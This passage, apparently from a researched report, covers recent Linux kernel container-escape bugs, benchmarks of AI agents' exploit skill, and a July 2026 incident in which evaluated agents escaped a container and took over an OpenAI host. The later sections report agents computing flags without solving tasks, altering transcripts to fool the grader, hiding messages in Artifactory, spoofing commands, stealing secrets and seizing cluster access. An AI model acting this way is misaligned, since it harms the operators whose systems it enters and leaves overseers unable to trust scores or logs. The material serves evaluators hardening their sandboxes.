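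That first exploit also disrupted the disclosure plan. Kim and the developers had agreed to keep the details private until May 12, but the ESP fix was already public. A researcher who didn't know about the agreement recognised what the fix was for and published an exploit on May 7. Kim released the full details the same day. Microsoft (2026) noted on May 8 that the ESP bug had a patch but the RxRPC bug did not. Ubuntu later released updates for both.

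It is less clear whether Dirty Frag allows container escape than it is for Copy Fail. Stanescu warned that it might, but knew of no public exploit that did. Docker's defaults should block the ESP bug, because an attacker must first configure an encrypted connection, which requires the capability to administer the process's network. A default container lacks this capability and cannot get it by creating a user namespace. To exploit the RxRPC bug, an attacker must choose the decryption key, which RxRPC takes from the kernel's keyring. Docker's default seccomp filter stops containers from using the keyring, so it probably blocks this bug too. A Kubernetes container with no seccomp filter has neither protection, though the host may restrict user namespaces in other ways.

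The patch for the ESP bug then exposed another one. The kernel can mark part of a packet as shared, meaning that code must copy it before changing it. According to Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)*, the kernel lost this mark when it merged pieces of network data, so later code treated the cached file pages as safe to overwrite. Rice describes this as a long-standing mistake that became exploitable only with the Dirty Frag patch. Kim, quoted in Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*, says the patch "accidentally activated" it.

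William Bowling, of the V12 team at the security company Zellic, found Fragnesia with an AI auditing tool and disclosed it on May 13, six days after Dirty Frag became public. Operators who had already installed the Dirty Frag patch were exposed again, but those who had disabled the ESP code were safe from both. According to *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (Stanescu, 2026), the bug affected Ubuntu kernels based on Linux 5.15 but not those based on 5.4 or earlier, so some of the code involved is probably newer than 2019. Fragnesia needs the same kind of encrypted connection as the ESP bug, so Docker's defaults should block it too.

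Patching or disabling the faulty code does not undo an earlier attack. Microsoft warns that altered contents can stay in the page cache afterwards and advises operators to check important files and consider clearing the cache. On an evaluation host, an agent's changes could therefore affect containers that start after the agent's own container is gone.

### DirtyDecrypt

DirtyDecrypt is another bug in decrypting in place, found in RxGK, a newer security option for RxRPC. The kernel should make a private copy of a shared page before decrypting the data, but the RxGK code skipped this step. The Hacker News (2026) lists Fedora, Arch Linux and openSUSE Tumbleweed as affected because they enable RxGK. It also warns that the bug could allow container escapes on machines with a vulnerable kernel.

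The Zellic and V12 team reported DirtyDecrypt on May 9, 2026, and learned that the kernel's developers had already fixed it. SecurityWeek's *PoC Released for DirtyDecrypt Linux Kernel Vulnerability* dates the fix to April. The bug is usually listed as CVE-2026-31635, but that may be the wrong number. NVD's *CVE-2026-31635 Detail* describes a reversed length check, which is a different mistake from the missing copy in DirtyDecrypt. VPN Central's *DirtyDecrypt Linux kernel exploit code released for local root escalation flaw* notes that the official description concerns a kernel crash, whereas DirtyDecrypt gives an attacker root. An operator who looks only for that number could misjudge what the fix is for.

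Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-31635*, a machine-written analysis, lists Linux 6.16 as the first vulnerable version. That version came out in July 2025, so the faulty code would have been less than a year old. The analysis also lists the ability to create user namespaces as a requirement. If that is right, Docker's default filter blocks the published exploit.

### Which of the 2026 bugs attackers used

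Attackers certainly used Copy Fail. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 1, two days after the disclosure.

Microsoft saw a small number of attacks that might have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, which is weaker evidence on Dirty Frag than some headlines suggest. Field Effect makes the stronger claim that Microsoft had observed Dirty Frag activity by May 8. In the intrusion Microsoft describes, someone logged in remotely, ran a program that immediately gained root, changed the login settings of an IT management system, and read and deleted users' session data. The intrusion did not start in a container.

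Qualys states in the title of *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks (Fragnesia) (CVE-2026-46300)* (2026) that attackers had exploited Fragnesia, but Microsoft and Help Net Security both reported at about the same time that there was no sign of this. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026), which covers nine bugs up to July, lists Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and DirtyDecrypt as not exploited, and only Copy Fail and a later bug called Bad Epoll as exploited. The Qualys title is probably a mistake, but public exploits exist for all nine bugs, so the lack of known attacks is little reassurance to anyone who runs untrusted code.

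### What recurs

| Bug | What an attacker could do | Faulty code dates from | Fixed | Did Docker's defaults block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty COW | Change readable files, including on disk | 2007 or earlier | October 2016 | No, though they stopped some exploits from escaping |
| CVE-2022-0185 | Corrupt kernel memory | 2019 | January 2022 | Yes |
| CVE-2022-0492 | Run a program as root on the host | 2008 | February 2022 | Yes, in two ways |
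| Dirty Pipe | Change cached files | 2016, exploitable from 2020 | February 2022 | No |
| Copy Fail | Change cached files | 2017 | By April 2026 | Not until Docker changed them |
| Dirty Frag | Change cached files | 2017 (ESP) and 2023 (RxRPC) | From May 2026 | ESP: should do; RxRPC: probably |
| Fragnesia | Change cached files | Uncertain, exploitable from May 2026 | May 2026 | Should do |
| DirtyDecrypt | Change cached files | Probably 2025 | April 2026 | Probably |

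Six of the eight entries let an attacker change file contents, and in all six the kernel was sharing memory to save time or space. The kernel checks a program's permissions when the program opens a file. Code that handles the data later gets a reference to a page of memory, and only a flag or convention marks that page as one it must not write to. In Dirty Pipe the flag was wrong, in Fragnesia it was lost, and the code behind DirtyDecrypt did not make the copy that the convention required. Tok concludes that the kernel's in-place and copy-avoiding code needs closer scrutiny. That seems right, but developers added these optimisations because copying is slow, and fixing Copy Fail meant removing one of them.

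User namespaces can let unprivileged users reach old kernel code that was written when developers could assume only the machine's administrator would use it. CVE-2022-0492 is an example. CVE-2022-0185 fits this explanation less well, because its code dates from 2019, when developers had known for years that unprivileged users could create user namespaces. It was simply a bug in code that those users could reach. For someone running containers, the remedy for both is to stop processes in the container from creating user namespaces.

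Several of the 2026 bugs were also in kernel modules that most machines never need. Modules are parts of the kernel that are loaded only when needed. A default container cannot load its own code into the kernel. But when a program requests an unusual network protocol, the kernel may automatically load the module for it from the host's disk, even if the program is in a container and has no special capabilities. Distributions supply different modules. Rice notes that Arch Linux is the only common distribution that ships by default the module containing PinTheft, another page-cache bug from May 2026.

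Code can also become reachable long after it was written. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a bug in networking code for IBM mainframes, which few people had examined because it could not run on ordinary computers. Recent kernels added a virtual device that lets the code run on any x86 machine, and an AI system built by the security company XBOW then found a way to get root through it. The attack may work from a container that has the capability to administer the machine's network, which default containers lack.

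Operators can disable modules they don't use. Blocking the ESP and RxRPC modules stopped Dirty Frag before patches were ready, but it broke some VPNs and the Andrew File System. A machine that only runs evaluations probably needs neither. It is hard to know which modules to disable before someone finds a bug in them. After the disclosures of May 2026, the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed a "killswitch" that would let an administrator turn off a single faulty function on a running machine until a fix was ready. This too would help only once the administrator knew about the bug.

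## How well can AI agents exploit kernel bugs?

By October 2026, AI agents could find unknown bugs in the latest Linux kernel and turn hundreds of them into working exploits for a little over $1,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the strongest models of 2025, had failed every attempt at the two hardest kernel tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, even though both tasks used bugs that had been public since 2017.

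These results involve three different skills: writing an exploit for a bug that someone has already described, recognising that an unfamiliar machine has a known bug, and finding a bug that nobody has reported. An agent that tries to take over its own host has to recognise or find a bug before it can exploit one, because nobody tells it what is wrong with the host's kernel.

### Exploiting a supplied bug

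*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests exploitation separately from discovery. It includes 898 real vulnerabilities, 193 of them in the Linux kernel. The kernel bugs come from kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for kernel exploits, and syzbot, its automated system for finding kernel crashes. The agent receives the kernel's source code, a description of the bug and a small program that triggers it. The agent has one two-hour attempt to build a working exploit.

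In the kernel tasks, the exploit starts inside a sandbox with restricted namespaces and capabilities, and even a process that has become root in a user namespace cannot get the flag. An agent that captures the flag has therefore escaped from something much like a container. The attempt counts as a success only if the agent used the supplied bug. Another AI agent checks this by reading the record of the run.

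The researchers switched off two defences for the main test, so the kernel loaded at a predictable address and ordinary users could create user namespaces. They then repeated the successful attempts with the defences on.

| Model | All tasks solved (of 898) | Kernel tasks solved (of 193) | Kernel tasks solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | 8 |
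| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 solved 11% of the kernel tasks, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 6%. But Mythos Preview solved 21% of the tasks on ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how fragile kernel exploits are, since they can depend on timing or on one build of the kernel. Other activity on the machine also makes the layout of kernel memory hard to predict, and a crash leaves little information about its cause.

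The results with defences on are more relevant to containers, because Linux normally randomises its kernel's address and Docker stops containers from creating user namespaces. With those defences on, GPT-5.5 solved 4% of the kernel tasks and Mythos Preview less than 2%. The true rates could be somewhat higher, since the researchers retried only tasks that an agent had already solved. They could also be lower in a default Docker container, which has a seccomp filter, because the paper's description of the sandbox doesn't mention one.

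There are other reasons to treat these scores as low estimates. Each agent had one two-hour attempt, which was too short for Mythos Preview to reach its limit. In a longer test on the whole benchmark, it was still solving new tasks well after two hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. The scores also exclude cases where an agent captured the flag by exploiting a different bug, which Mythos Preview did in 69 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 90 across all types of software. Excluding them makes sense when measuring skill with a particular bug, but they still matter for containment because the agent got out.

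The highest achievable score is unknown because some of the crashes that syzbot finds may be impossible to exploit, and many of the benchmark's tasks have no reference solution. A model that solves 11% of the kernel tasks may therefore be solving a larger share of the solvable ones.

Wang and colleagues compared two judging agents with human reviewers on 58 successful runs. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans every time, but the judge built on Claude twice accepted an exploit that used an unrelated bug. Only the Claude judge scored the Mythos Preview runs, so that model's total may be slightly too high.

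The models were also tested with their safety filters off. When the researchers restored OpenAI's default filters, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5, usually before it had run any commands. OpenAI now offers vetted professionals a model that refuses much less often. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that this model completed 95% of requests in an internal test covering exploit chains, privilege escalation and similar work. The test measured how often the model agreed to help, so it shows little about how often its exploits would work.

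Newer models have probably improved on the May results. According to OpenAI, all three sizes of GPT-5.6 do better on ExploitGym when they reason for longer. But that finding covers the whole benchmark, only about a fifth of which concerns the kernel.

### Recognising a known bug on an unfamiliar machine

SandboxEscapeBench is closer to the situation of an agent trying to escape its container. The agent is told to look for weaknesses in the container runtime, the configuration or the kernel, but not which weakness is present, and it has no search tool. All 18 tasks use publicly documented weaknesses, so a model may have learned the relevant exploit in training.

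A security expert rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need to complete it. The easiest tasks take less than ten minutes and the hardest take one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently and mostly agreed to within one level. Marchand and colleagues gave each model five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write).

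GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in about half of their attempts overall. They solved most of the easy tasks, which mainly involve careless configuration, and succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3. Only three of the seven level 3 tasks concern the kernel (Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and the control-group flaw CVE-2022-0492), so the 40% is not a success rate for kernel bugs. Neither model solved any tasks at level 4 or at level 5, which includes the two hardest kernel tasks.

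The scores depended on persistence as well as skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its attempts, well below the older GPT-5's rate. In 92% of its failures it stopped before the budget ran out, often with a message that it could not continue without authorisation. The Claude models continued until they ran out of tokens. When a model stops early, a low score is weak evidence that it could not have escaped.

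The researchers also ran the test with hints that told the agent the type of vulnerability or its CVE number. With budgets below 100,000 tokens, hints helped both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 a great deal. With larger budgets, they barely changed GPT-5's success on hard tasks but roughly doubled Opus 4.5's, which shows that recognising the bug was a large part of the problem for Opus 4.5, at least. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 gathers useful information about the machine while it searches for the bug, and that a hint makes it search too narrowly.

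Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only around a dollar, so an attacker could afford to make many. Whether many short attempts beat one long attempt depends on the task. In a task involving a capability for reading files, successful attempts all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the agent had to do a certain minimum of work. In another, where the container could see the host's processes, successful attempts varied widely in length, and several short attempts might have worked as well as a long one. An agent that never succeeds at a task on a small budget can sometimes succeed on a larger one, so repeated failures on a small budget don't show that a container is safe.

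Within two months of releasing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once in five attempts each, including the two level 5 kernel tasks. It failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14. Success on the hard tasks levelled off at the largest token budgets. These crashes were a major cause, so it is unclear whether the models had reached the limit of their skill.

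The comparison between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview overstates the effect of the model, since Mythos Preview had 40 times the token budget. But the budget can't explain everything, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had the same 100 million tokens as Mythos Preview and failed more than twice as often, in 31 and 32 of their attempts.

Solving all six kernel tasks is also not the same as escaping from a default container through six kernel bugs. Several of the tasks loosen the container's settings:

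- One has no kernel bug at all. The container shares the host's process IDs and has a capability that lets it interfere with other processes.
- CVE-2022-0492 works only if the protections that Docker normally applies against it are missing.
- In the task for a bug in eBPF, the kernel's system for running small programs inside itself, the container has a broad administrative capability and no seccomp filter.
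- The intended solutions for Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe overwrite the host's files for scheduled jobs. The container must be able to read those files for this to work, and a default container normally cannot.

The remaining task, a memory bug in the code for raw network packets, may come closest to an escape from a default container, because Docker grants the required capability by default, but its kernel is version 4.8, from 2016. The benchmark is good evidence that models can identify and exploit a known weakness. It can't measure how often they would find one on a well-maintained host, since every task has at least one weakness and the agent is told to find a way out.

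Agents have also recognised bugs that nobody asked them to look for. While Marchand and colleagues were developing the eBPF task, Claude Opus 4.5 checked the kernel's version, worked out that it was old enough to have Dirty COW, and exploited that bug instead. In a more consequential case, which was not part of any benchmark's design, agents in OpenAI's evaluation environment gained root on their host on July 19, 2026. According to OpenAI, they noticed that the host's kernel had a recently published vulnerability and adapted the public exploit. The agents had to match an unfamiliar machine to a bug that was too recent for them to have learned about it the way they might have learned about Dirty COW.

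### Finding new bugs and exploiting them

AI tools had helped find Copy Fail and Fragnesia by the spring of 2026. InfoQ (2026) describes five more confirmed kernel vulnerabilities that the researcher Nicholas Carlini found with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They were in code for file sharing, fast input and output, and locking. InfoQ also quotes a comment about bugs that had been in Linux for 23 years.

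Finding a bug is different from exploiting it, but agents tend to produce more useful findings than earlier automated tools. According to Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by InfoQ, fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs, produce crashes that can remain unexplained for months. He says an agent instead forms a hypothesis about a bug, tests it, and describes which input reaches the faulty code and what an attacker could do with the bug. An exploit writer needs much of that information.

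Reports of agents developing entire exploits followed in the same year. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had, without human help, developed privilege escalation exploits on Linux that used subtle race conditions and bypassed kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR). This shows that the model could develop such exploits, but not how often it succeeds.

In mid-2026, experienced exploit writers did not yet see AI as a replacement for their own judgement. *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (STAR Labs, July 2026) describes how a researcher prepared a kernel exploit for the TyphoonPWN hacking competition, using AI to find the bug, write a first program that triggered it, and improve the odds of winning a race condition. AI made the work much quicker, but it had "clear blind spots", and the researcher still had to make the important decisions when fine-tuning the exploit.

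OpenAI's run three months later was on a different scale. In OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026, the company describes a system of agents that finds kernel bugs, exploits them and writes patches. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* sets out the stages of the October run:

1. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the code.
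2. A second group examined that code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each bug in isolated virtual machines. They reproduced 1,724 of them, or 75%, in 30 hours.
4. Agents then tried to exploit the most promising bugs on machines with the normal protections of a Linux distribution. They produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root, and 291 demonstrations of leaked information.

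Some exploits used the same flaw, and grouping those together left 948 distinct vulnerabilities. Human researchers reviewed the exploits and patches before sending anything to the kernel's developers.

OpenAI's agents turned more than half of the reproduced bugs into root exploits, while GPT-5.5 solved 4% of ExploitGym's kernel tasks with defences on. The two results can't be used to measure how much models improved between May and October. OpenAI's agents used a newer model, but the tasks also differed. The agents could choose the most promising of their own findings, did not face ExploitGym's two-hour limit, and started their exploits from an ordinary desktop account rather than from inside a sandbox.

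OpenAI's own earlier runs are a better comparison for the October figures, which come from a model OpenAI had not yet released. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 root exploits, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI*.

| Run | Root exploits | Cost in API credits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,095 |
| Unreleased model, October 2026 | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,279 |
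| Test on a hardened kernel | 21 | $32,936 | about $1,568 |

The October run produced 948 exploits, almost six times the July run's 166, for 2.4 times the money. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports an earlier figure of 24 exploits for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Some of the gain may come from changes OpenAI made to the system around the model after human reviewers found that some agents in an early run had exploited the wrong bug. Still, the rise from 24 exploits to 948 is large enough that better models are probably a major cause.

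The last row of the table comes from a test on an adapted version of kernelCTF, which uses a hardened kernel with less code for an attacker to reach. The system found only 21 root exploits, but OpenAI spent about 1/37 as much as on the October run, so the cost per exploit was only slightly higher. It isn't clear whether spending more would have produced many more exploits or whether the agents had already found most of the exploits possible on the hardened kernel. For comparison, kernelCTF itself had accepted 26 zero-day privilege escalation exploits from all participants in 2026.

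The competitions Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN have paid people $20,000 and $70,000 respectively for a Linux privilege escalation exploit. OpenAI uses those prices to value the 948 October exploits at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. The total means little because no competition would buy that many, but the difference in cost per exploit between human and AI work is meaningful.

In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI also found 10 techniques that were new to both it and outside kernel experts. The total for the July run was also 166. If the sample was that run, GPT-5.6 Sol was already inventing techniques, not only copying published ones.

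Other people also knew about some of the 948 bugs. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, developers had already fixed 61 in the main version of the kernel and prepared patches for another 43, and people were publicly discussing 299 more. Some agents may have rediscovered bugs that other people were finding at about the same time. This doesn't greatly weaken the result, because the agents still had to find and exploit those bugs, and more than half of the 948 are in none of these groups.

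A more important limit is that the run measured a large system rather than a single agent. OpenAI's agents divided the work, could read the kernel's source code, and had spare virtual machines on which to test exploits that might crash. An agent in a container usually has one host, and it loses its chance to escape if it crashes that host. The average of $1,279 per exploit also includes the cost of failed attempts spread over thousands of candidate bugs. It doesn't mean that an agent with that budget could expect to break into whatever machine it was running on.

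### From a desktop account to a container

The agents in the October run attacked a stock desktop system from an ordinary user's account. It is unknown how many of their 948 exploits would work from inside a container.

A default container's restrictions would certainly block some of these exploits, because code in the container can reach less of the kernel than a desktop user can. Others would reach the bug but, like several public Dirty COW exploits, would need changes before they affected the host.

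Some container restrictions make kernel bugs harder to exploit, but root in a default container also has a few capabilities that an ordinary desktop user lacks, including the one for raw network packets. An attacker there can therefore sometimes reach kernel code that a desktop user cannot.

In the 2018 study by Lin and colleagues, 4 of 37 exploits worked in a default container. At that rate, about 100 of OpenAI's 948 exploits would escape. This is only an illustration, since the study is old and used unmodified exploits. But an attacker needs only one bug that works on the host, so even a much lower rate would matter.

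Tests in which the exploit starts with restricted access are more informative. GPT-5.5 solved eight kernel tasks in ExploitGym with defences on. These tasks involved a sandbox of namespaces and limited capabilities, and the model could not create user namespaces to reach more kernel code. These results show that an agent can escape a container-like sandbox by exploiting a kernel memory bug, at least when someone supplies the bug. OpenAI's 21 exploits on the hardened kernel show that agents can also find new bugs in a kernel stripped of much of the code they might attack. Neither test measured whether an agent can find a new kernel bug from inside a default Docker container and use it to reach the host.

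OpenAI's researchers advise treating an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches as "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor". The October run suggests that the latest patches alone would not have been enough, because the agents were attacking the newest version of the kernel.

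## What happened when agents under evaluation took over a host?

On July 19, 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI used a publicly known Linux kernel vulnerability, CVE-2026-53362, to escape a container and gain root access on its host, then moved on to connected systems. The same day, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster (a group of machines managed together) and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI described these events on August 26 in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Most of the report covers a different event, in which agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face earlier in July.

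### The vulnerability

CVE-2026-53362 is a bug in the Linux kernel's IPv6 code. It lets a program make the kernel write past the end of the memory set aside for a packet. According to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, an ordinary user in a container can exploit it to become root on the host. The bug had been in Linux since version 6.0, released in 2022.

SIRP's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) dates the public record of the flaw to July 4. A researcher using the name qwerty-po submitted a demonstration the same day, and the agents used the flaw 15 days later. The US agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 27, the day after OpenAI published its report. AI Analytics' *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) gives CISA's deadline for fixing it as August 30. Paganini (2026) notes in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* that CISA listed a flaw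 in the package software Artifactory at the same time. OpenAI's agents had exploited that flaw too, so OpenAI's report probably prompted both entries.

For 39 days, CISA's list did not show that anyone had exploited the bug. On July 23, four days after the agents used it, UW–Madison wrote that there were no reports of exploitation. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-53362* shows an automated estimate of a 1% chance of exploitation beside confirmation that the bug has been exploited.

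UW–Madison suggested that anyone who couldn't patch right away stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces, so the published exploit probably needed to create one. Docker's defaults would have blocked that, but this container ran on Kubernetes, which often lacks the same protection. OpenAI doesn't describe the container's settings.

### The container belonged to a shared service

The agents used the kernel bug to escape from a container that belonged to Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, rather than from the containers set up for their own tasks. This is easy to miss. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, for example, describes the host only as a machine underlying the agents' testing environment.

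Agents sometimes have to install software, but OpenAI did not want their sandboxes to contact the internet directly, so it used Artifactory to fetch packages, keep copies, and pass them on to the sandboxes. Artifactory therefore had to accept requests from code that OpenAI did not trust, and it had internet access that the sandboxes lacked.

Agents had been misusing Artifactory for weeks. In May they began leaving each other messages in it, and on June 26 they exploited a flaw to become its administrators. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July, but the agents found further flaws and on July 13 ran their own code inside it. By July 19 they needed only the kernel bug to get from Artifactory's container to its host.

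Even if OpenAI had already been running every task in a separate virtual machine, an agent could still have sent requests to Artifactory, because it was allowed to install packages. A flaw in Artifactory could then have let the agent run code in Artifactory's container, which shared a kernel with a host in the research cluster. Evaluators therefore have to treat any service that runs in a container and is reachable from sandboxes, such as a web cache or a server that scores answers, as a place from which an agent might attack a kernel.

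Agents could also interfere with each other's tasks through Artifactory, without exploiting a kernel. From July 9, agents tried to replace a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled, and they succeeded. Any task that later requested the image could have received theirs, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

### The order of events on July 19

| Time (UTC) | Event |
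|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by Artifactory's cloud accounts |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store |
| 15:59 | Agents become root on Artifactory's host through the kernel bug |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:00 | An agent takes over the connections to a task's target program |
| 17:34 | Agents capture a flag |
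| 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the evaluation |

OpenAI writes that root access on the host allowed the agents to move through the connected environment. But the agents read the 956 secrets 76 minutes before they became root, using credentials taken from another compromised machine or from the same machine by some earlier means. OpenAI doesn't say which. The secrets are therefore poor evidence of what the kernel exploit itself gave the agents.

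In a separate evaluation run that day, agents built on a different internal model found key material in Artifactory's cache and used it to make themselves Artifactory administrators. OpenAI then says "this escalation" gave agents administrator rights over the Kubernetes cluster and credentials for several internal services. The agents used those credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed a few internal systems to the internet. It's unclear whether "this escalation" means the kernel exploit, the new administrator access, or both.

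The kernel exploit gave the agents control of one host, and OpenAI says it also helped them reach others. It is uncertain how much else depended on the exploit.

### Why this was not the Hugging Face intrusion

Agents working on the same benchmark, ExploitGym, compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Agents had been reaching the internet through flaws in Artifactory since July 8, and on July 9 two of them also gained root in the virtual machine around a task sandbox. OpenAI says the actions against its own infrastructure did not lead or contribute to the Hugging Face compromise. The dates support this at least for the kernel exploit, which came six days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

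On July 19, the second set of agents found key material left over from the earlier activity in a part of the cache that anyone with access to Artifactory could read. OpenAI had already rebuilt Artifactory once, but that was before the July 13 attack in which agents stole the key.

Accounts differ on when the campaign against OpenAI's own systems began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates it from July 13 to July 19, but SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), which covers a talk by OpenAI staff, gives a start date of July 8. The technical report begins with the image replacement on July 9. The accounts probably differ because they use different definitions of an attack on OpenAI, and the differences do not affect the date of the kernel exploit.

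### What the agents were trying to achieve

The best evidence on the agents' aims comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left in Artifactory. Almost all of this material dates from July 7 to July 13, the last day OpenAI allowed the investigation to cover.

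OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Within hours of starting their main message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task without solving it.

The agents kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without the supplied bug. Much of their later work aimed to fool that grader. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, alter their transcripts, and interfere with the grading. METR concludes that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the grader never checked whether they had used the supplied bug, so the flags they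 already had would have passed.

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) had said the agents were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face. METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had a way to produce flags. But METR relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calls those agents' analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An AI reader that accepts another agent's reasoning too easily could misjudge that agent's motives.

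METR's explanation plausibly applies to July 19 as well, although nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of it. The agents were again working on ExploitGym, and one took over its own target, which was one of the approaches METR had seen the week before. According to a fuller account that OpenAI gave later, which Zvi quotes in *AI #195*, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The code would have been useful to agents that wanted to understand or fool a grader.

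That motive explains the secrets less well, since few of the 956 secrets could have had anything to do with grading. OpenAI offers a possible reason, reporting that some agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

The account of July 19 comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI's lawyers brought in the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate the key findings. METR did not see the technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

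### What control of an evaluation host exposes

An agent with root on a host can read and change the files and memory of every ordinary container there. What else it can reach depends on what the evaluator keeps on the machine. In a simple set-up, the evaluation harness runs on the same host as the sandboxes, so an agent that takes over the host also controls the program that scores it.

| What is exposed | What root on the host allows | Evidence from OpenAI on July 19 |
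|---|---|---|
| Other runs | Reading or changing the work of other agents on the machine | Partly documented: an agent took over connections that other agents were using |
| Answers and grading code | Copying flags and solutions, or changing the grader | Documented in OpenAI's later account: agents retrieved grading code and changed settings |
| Stored credentials | Using the host's keys to enter other systems | Documented, but agents read the 956 secrets before the recorded host takeover |
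| Logs | Deleting or rewriting the record of what agents did | Inference: agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool, but OpenAI reports no altered logs |
| Scores | Getting a pass without solving the task | Inference |

Not all of the documented entries follow from the kernel exploit. The agent that took over the connections at 17:00 had become root in the container holding its own target, and OpenAI doesn't connect this with the takeover of Artifactory's host an hour earlier. OpenAI also doesn't say that any agent's sandbox was running on that host. The effect on other runs could be much larger on a machine that runs dozens of sandboxes on one kernel, because one successful exploit would expose all of them.

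Stored credentials can do the most damage outside the evaluation, because they remain useful after the host is gone. The agents at OpenAI obtained master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the company's security monitoring sensors. An evaluation host may also hold the key the harness uses to call the model, or credentials for a container image registry or a cloud account that can start more machines. Evaluators can check which credentials a host holds before running any agent, and a host with few credentials is much less useful to an attacker.

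METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale spoofing, in which the agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both may be right, because a log can accurately record the command a model requested even if something in the sandbox then ran another. An agent with root on the machine that stores the logs could instead edit the files directly, though this would not change any copies the harness had already sent elsewhere.

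The flag captured at 17:34 shows why scores become hard to trust. OpenAI describes the capture as a genuine solution, in which the agents exploited a memory bug in the program they were supposed to attack, and that may well be correct. But half an hour earlier, an agent in the same evaluation environment had taken control of the connections to a target, and agents had known how to compute flags for more than a week, so it's impossible to tell from the flag alone whether the exploit was real or staged.

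After a host takeover, the results of every run on the machine are in doubt, including those of agents that did nothing wrong. The agent that took over the host may have changed their files, given them answers or broken their targets, so their scores could be too high or too low. To keep any of the results, an evaluator would have to establish when the takeover began and which runs it could have affected. Rerunning the evaluation on a clean machine is probably easier.

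### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm almost four hours before the recorded takeover of the host, but staff did not begin stopping ExploitGym runs until 98 minutes after the takeover. They had received earlier warnings. On June 27, an alert led responders to agents that were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

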